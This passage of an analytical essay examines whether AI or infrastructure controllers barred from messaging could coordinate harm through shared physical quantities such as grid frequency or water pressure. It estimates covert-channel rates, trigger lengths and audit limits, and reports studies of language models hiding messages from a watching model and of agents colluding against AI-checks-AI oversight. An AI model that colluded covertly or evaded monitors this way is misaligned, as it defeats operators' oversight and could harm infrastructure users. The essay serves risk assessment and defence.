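Only separating the equipment reduces an implicit channel's capacity to zero, so an operator needs to know how many bits separately controlled systems would need to do harm together. The number depends mostly on what the systems share before they start. It can be very small, and for some joint actions it is zero.

### Six premises

The worry that controllers barred from messaging could jointly cause harm rests on six premises, all of which must hold for the same controllers at the same time.

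| Premise | Evidence for it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The controllers share a physical state | Every case so far, from a DC bus to a continental grid | Very little |
| They can change the state and read each other's changes | Converters sent data over a 48-volt line, and 3 MW of heaters sent data across Britain | A small device cannot send over a large grid in a practical time |
| They have a code | Engineers can write one, and agents that train together often develop one | Whether controllers from separate designers would find one in a noisy physical quantity |
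| The channel is fast enough | True of short choices on most channels | How much the controllers share beforehand |
| Nobody notices in time | A short message can end before a detector has enough readings | How well operators would do with a meter on every machine |
| They have a reason to cooperate in harm | Pricing algorithms seem to have learned to collude for profit | Whether infrastructure controllers would ever have such a reason |

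The last premise has the weakest support. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses German petrol stations, which began widely adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017. Assad and colleagues found in 2020 that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. The algorithms apparently learned to keep prices high without anyone needing to intend it. But high prices were profitable for each station, and such algorithms are designed to increase profit. Damaging the main would not increase a pump controller's reward unless that reward were badly designed.

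Controllers could also share a goal that conflicts with the operator's. Hammond and colleagues call such agents jointly misaligned and point out that they would have no rivalry to overcome before cooperating. Copies of one AI model might not need to bargain. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate, since the copy will probably reach the same decision.

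Six premises can each look likely and still be unlikely to all be true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, there would be only a 26% chance that all six were. The evidence for them also comes from different systems. The converters had a code from their designers, the British heaters were large and operated openly, and the agents that invented private codes were playing a card game with noiseless hints. Some premises also make others less likely. A stronger signal carries more bits but is easier to detect, and the small grids on which one battery can send a message serve few people.

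A common origin makes several premises more likely at once. Two copies of one model are more likely than two different models to share a code and to share any flaw that would make them cooperate in harm. An operator who runs copies of the same model on both pumps therefore shouldn't multiply the premises' probabilities as if they were independent.

### Choosing a plan and sending a plan

If two controllers hold the same list of M equally likely plans, one needs log₂ M bits to tell the other which to follow. For 1,024 plans, that is 10 bits, which take 75 seconds to send at 7.5 seconds per bit, the rate of the smart-meter reset broadcast over grid frequency. Doubling the list adds only one bit, so sending a choice from about a million plans takes 20 bits, or 150 seconds.

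A receiver that does not already have the plan needs far more information. A text of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, is 16,000 bits and would take about 33 hours to send at the same rate. A terabyte, about the capacity of a laptop's disk, would take about two million years.

The time needed to send the text also depends on what both controllers already have. Letters in ordinary writing are partly predictable, so two controllers with the same language model could use it to compress the text. At 1.5 bits per character, sending the text would take about six hours.

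The next table applies the same comparison to other channels. These channels cover most of the range of speeds in the cases so far, except for the British heaters, which have no published rate. Most of the rates are calculations or upper limits, so real transmissions would probably take longer.

| Channel | Rate | Choice among 1,024 plans | Text of 2,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power talk on a DC bus | 100 bits per second | 0.1 second | 2.7 minutes |
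| Smart-meter reset | 1 bit per 7.5 seconds | 75 seconds | 33 hours |
| Generator setting on a diesel island | 12 bits per hour | 50 minutes | 8 weeks |
| Water main, signal at a tenth of the noise power | 0.8 bit per hour | 12.5 hours | More than 2 years |
| Heating in adjoining offices | 2 bits per day | 5 days | 22 years |
| Weekly orders for stock | 1 bit per week | 10 weeks | About 300 years |

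A choice among ready-made plans could arrive within a day on the first four channels. Only the first delivers a new plan in minutes.

Staying hidden widens the gap in sending time between short and long messages. Under the square-root law of Bash and colleagues, a sender that takes four times as long can hide only twice as many bits. With one reading a second and the detection limits used earlier, a sender could hide 10 bits in about 42 minutes but would need about 200 years to hide the 16,000-bit text.

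A simple "start now" takes more than one bit in practice, because the receiver must also avoid starting by accident. Suppose noise looks to the receiver like a random series of highs and lows, and the receiver checks for the starting pattern every 7.5 seconds, or about 4.2 million times a year. To keep the chance of a false start below 1% a year, the pattern must be 29 bits long, which takes about three and a half minutes to send. If both controllers have accurate clocks and check only once a day at a fixed time, 16 bits are enough, but they must again share the clock and the fixed time beforehand.

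Controllers that share plans in advance still need the information, but they receive most of it before they enter service, when their designer writes the software or a training run produces it. The operator can examine the software at that stage, although a plan stored in a neural network is much harder to find than one stored as text.

### How little communication coordination needs

*Coordination Capacity* (Cuff, Permuter and Cover, 2009) examines which combinations of actions separate machines can produce when the links between them have limited rates. Communication theory usually deals with how fast one machine can send data to another. The paper calls the full set of answers to its question the coordination capacity region.

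Cuff and colleagues first show that machines can produce any joint pattern of behaviour without communication links if they are free to choose their own actions and can all observe the same random quantity. They only have to agree beforehand how each will act on each value. The paper's example is a time stamp that every machine feeds into the same random-number generator.

A shared physical state can supply the random quantity. Suppose two battery controllers have the same numbered list of ten harmless operating schedules. Each reads the grid frequency at noon to the nearest thousandth of a hertz and uses the last digit to choose a schedule, so both use schedule 3 if the reading is 50.013 Hz. An outsider cannot predict the schedule, but the controllers match every day, compared with one day in ten if they chose randomly and independently. Because neither controller sends a signal, a detector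 for deliberate modulation would not detect the coordination.

Meter errors make the match imperfect. If the two readings differ by 0.0001 Hz before rounding, they round to different digits about one day in ten. Rounding to the nearest hundredth of a hertz would reduce that to one day in a hundred.

The problem changes when one machine's action depends on something outside its control. Say that chance determines A's action X, and B must choose an action Y that fits it. Cuff and colleagues proved that the link from A to B then needs a rate of at least

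R = I(X;Y),

the mutual information between the two actions, which is the number of bits that one action supplies about the other. If R is zero, B's action has to be statistically independent of A's.

Their main example is the division of work. Someone deals A one of k tasks at random, and B has to pick a different one, with each of the others equally likely. Someone who does not know A's task has k possibilities for B's, and someone who does know it has k − 1. The difference in uncertainty is

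log₂ k − log₂(k − 1) = log₂(k/(k − 1)).

| Number of tasks | Bits for B to avoid A's task | Bits for B to do the same task as A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 6.6 |

The last column comes from the same theorem, with Y equal to X. Systems need very little information to choose different tasks when there are many tasks. Copying a random choice takes more information as the number of tasks grows.

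A state that everybody can read also saves bits when there are more receivers. With three tasks and three controllers, A can announce its task once, using 1.58 bits. By prior arrangement, B then takes the lower-numbered remaining task and C takes the higher. If A has to send B and C separate messages instead, the lowest equal rates Cuff and colleagues report are 0.89 bits each, or 1.78 in total.

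These rates are averages over long series of actions, in which only the proportions have to be correct, so for a single joint action A may have to send a whole bit where the formula gives 0.15. *Zero Error Coordination* (2015) uses a definition closer to the single-action case, since it specifies which actions are permissible for each observation but not how often each should occur.

A public random quantity cannot replace A's private information. Cuff and colleagues proved that adding one does not lower the rate needed to get the long-run proportions right. The battery controllers could both follow the noon reading without a message, but B could not learn from the reading that A's battery had overheated.

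Rare events need very little communication on average. If A's private condition occurs on one random day in 1,000, B can act on exactly the right days with an average of 0.011 bit per day, or about 4 bits a year. The average is so low because the condition is absent on nearly every day, and an efficient code uses almost no bits to report that.

### Being sure that the others will act

A controller that acts alone might achieve nothing or expose itself, so it may want to be certain that the others will act too. Computer scientists study this requirement through the coordinated-attack problem, which Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks. They start without a plan and can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost.

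General A proposes dawn and the messenger arrives. A doesn't know that he arrived, so B sends him back with a confirmation. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and A has to confirm the confirmation. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that no number of messages is enough:

1. Suppose some procedure guarantees a joint attack after a certain number of messages arrive.
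2. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
3. Since the generals always attack together, the receiver must attack even if that message is lost.
4. The last message was therefore unnecessary. The same argument removes the one before it, and so on until no messages are left.
5. With no messages, the generals have no plan and do not attack, which contradicts step 1.

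The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one of these levels. Halpern and Moses proved that generals can be guaranteed to attack together only if they have common knowledge of the attack, and that unreliable messages cannot produce it.

The proof assumes that the generals have no prior plan, as *A computer scientist looks at game theory* also points out. If both already intend to attack at five o'clock and share a clock, they need no messenger, because at five it becomes common knowledge that it is five.

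A state that everyone observes has an advantage over private messages, because each observer can know that the others have seen it too. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a group of children, at least two of whom have muddy foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not its own, so all of them know that somebody is muddy. Their father's announcement that somebody is muddy still helps them, because each child now knows that the others have heard it. Telling each child in private would not help. Computers that base their knowledge on one common memory are in a similar position, because all of them can read whatever any one of them can read there.

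Delay and noise prevent a change in a physical state from becoming common knowledge. Suppose a change reaches B either at once or after ε seconds, and neither controller can tell which. A has to wait ε seconds to be sure that B has noticed. It takes another ε seconds before A can be sure that B knows this, and each further level of knowledge takes ε seconds more. Common knowledge would require infinitely many levels, so the controllers never reach it. Halpern and Moses conclude that practical systems without a perfectly shared clock cannot make any new fact common knowledge.

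Separately controlled systems still coordinate all the time, because few tasks require them to act at exactly the same moment. If every receiver is certain to get a broadcast within ε seconds of the others, they can all be sure of acting within ε seconds of one another. Large disturbances cross a thousand miles of the eastern US grid in about two seconds, so ε could be a few seconds there. It could be hours between distant rooms in a building.

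Noise is a more serious obstacle because a receiver may miss the signal. If A signals two receivers that each independently decode it correctly 99% of the time, both will act in about 98% of cases, and only one will act in about 2%. A longer signal reduces the chance that only one acts, but never to zero. A can check its own reading of the shared state, as the sender does in power talk, but this does not show that the receivers read it correctly.

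The theorem rules out only a guarantee of coordinated action. Halpern and Moses say that when messages are reasonably reliable, a procedure can make it very probable that the second general attacks if the first does. The theorem also matters less when harm grows with the number of participants. If 60 sites each had a 5% chance of missing a signal, an average of 57 would still act. An operator could rely on the theorem to prevent joint action only if the controllers refused to act without complete certainty.

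### American limits on covert channels

The US Defense Department's 1983 criteria for evaluating secure computers include a section called *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. The guideline classes rates above 100 bits per second as high and rates below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It tolerates the slow channels because eliminating them could greatly reduce performance. It also recommends that a secure system be able to audit any channel faster than 1 bit in ten seconds. The smart-meter broadcast, at 0.13 bit per second, would be acceptable in most settings but fast enough that the system should be able to audit it.

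Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a later government guide, wrote that the lower limits were "not justified based on any specific policy". He argued that a suitable limit depends on what might leak, and compared two cases:

| What could leak | Rate of the channel | Result | Limit he considered suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 satellite images of about 2 million bits each | 10,000 bits per second | 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the data | 10,000 bits per second or more |
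| A 64-bit encryption key that is valid for 8 hours | 0.1 bit per second | The whole key in under 11 minutes | 0.002 bit per second |

The second limit works because the key expires before it fully leaks, but a trigger can be much shorter than a key and may not expire. At 0.002 bit per second, sending a 10-bit choice among 1,024 plans takes 83 minutes, and sending the 29-bit starting pattern takes about four hours. The controller that needs to know about an event on one random day in 1,000 uses, on average, less than 1/700,000 of the 0.1 bit per second at which auditing begins.

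Capacity can be a misleading measure when the message is short. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) gives an invented example of a noiseless channel in which the first bit takes one unit of time and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. The channel's capacity is zero because its long-run rate falls towards zero, but it still delivers four bits without error in 15 units of time. Moskowitz and Kang proposed also judging a channel by the length of the message it might carry and how accurately the message would arrive.

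Auditing is also less useful against a trigger than against a leak. An auditor who discovers a leak after an hour can still protect whatever has not yet leaked, but controllers that need only 75 seconds to choose a plan may have acted before the auditor looks at the record.

A limit strict enough to stop short messages would require much more noise in the channel. To keep two controllers from exchanging 10 bits in a year, an operator would have to hold the channel below about 0.0000003 bit per second. On the water main, the noise power would have to be more than 700 times its present level, which would make the random swings in pressure more than 25 times as large.

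A trigger has to act through a machine that the operator owns, so the operator can cap what that machine is able to do, whatever message it receives. Someone guarding secrets lacks this advantage, because a stolen key is useful to an outsider they may never find.

### How serious is hidden coordination?

Hammond and colleagues treat hidden cooperation between AI systems as a serious risk, partly because many safety methods depend on it not happening. Some of these methods use one AI system to check another's work, and the check is worthless if the two secretly cooperate. The same reasoning applies to infrastructure wherever an operator relies on one controller to limit another's mistakes.

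The evidence considered here that AI systems can communicate secretly comes mostly from text. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues (2024), one language model hid a message in ordinary-looking writing for another to find, while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. The models had no special training for the task, and they did better when sender and receiver had background knowledge that the watcher lacked. These models are several generations old, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. The researchers also told the sender to hide a message, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would do this without being told to.

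*Colosseum* (2026) is about auditing collusion among AI agents that are meant to cooperate. Remedies have received less attention, but Hammond and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Cartea and colleagues, which found that making sellers choose from more widely spaced prices can obstruct collusion. Similarly, a thermostat that reads only in whole degrees hides small signals.

There is a strong case for worrying more about failures with a shared cause. The data centres in Virginia removed about 3,800 MW of demand in July 2026, and Germany's solar inverters could have shut down 9 GW at once. Similar settings and one shared reading, both already widespread, were enough in each case, without a code, a hidden signal or a reason to cause harm.

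Systems with ordinary network access have little reason to use a slow physical channel. A broadband link of 100 million bits per second carries the 2,000-character text in less than a thousandth of a second, compared with 33 hours through grid frequency. The supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in METR's report, for example, used shared software.

For most operators, these arguments justify dealing with common settings and network links first. They are weaker for an operator who has already closed the network links and relies on the controllers acting independently. The physical channel may then be the only one left, and a few bits may be enough to coordinate a harmful action.

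There is little direct evidence about AI controllers. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the vast majority of work on AI collusion was speculative or showed collusion only in simple settings. The experiments on physical systems in the earlier sections each test part of the argument. Chen and Gündüz designed their leader and follower to signal, the trained traffic lights had a data link, and the agents in the local energy market received summaries of the whole system. None of these experiments tested AI controllers that were linked only by a shared physical quantity and could gain from a harmful joint action.
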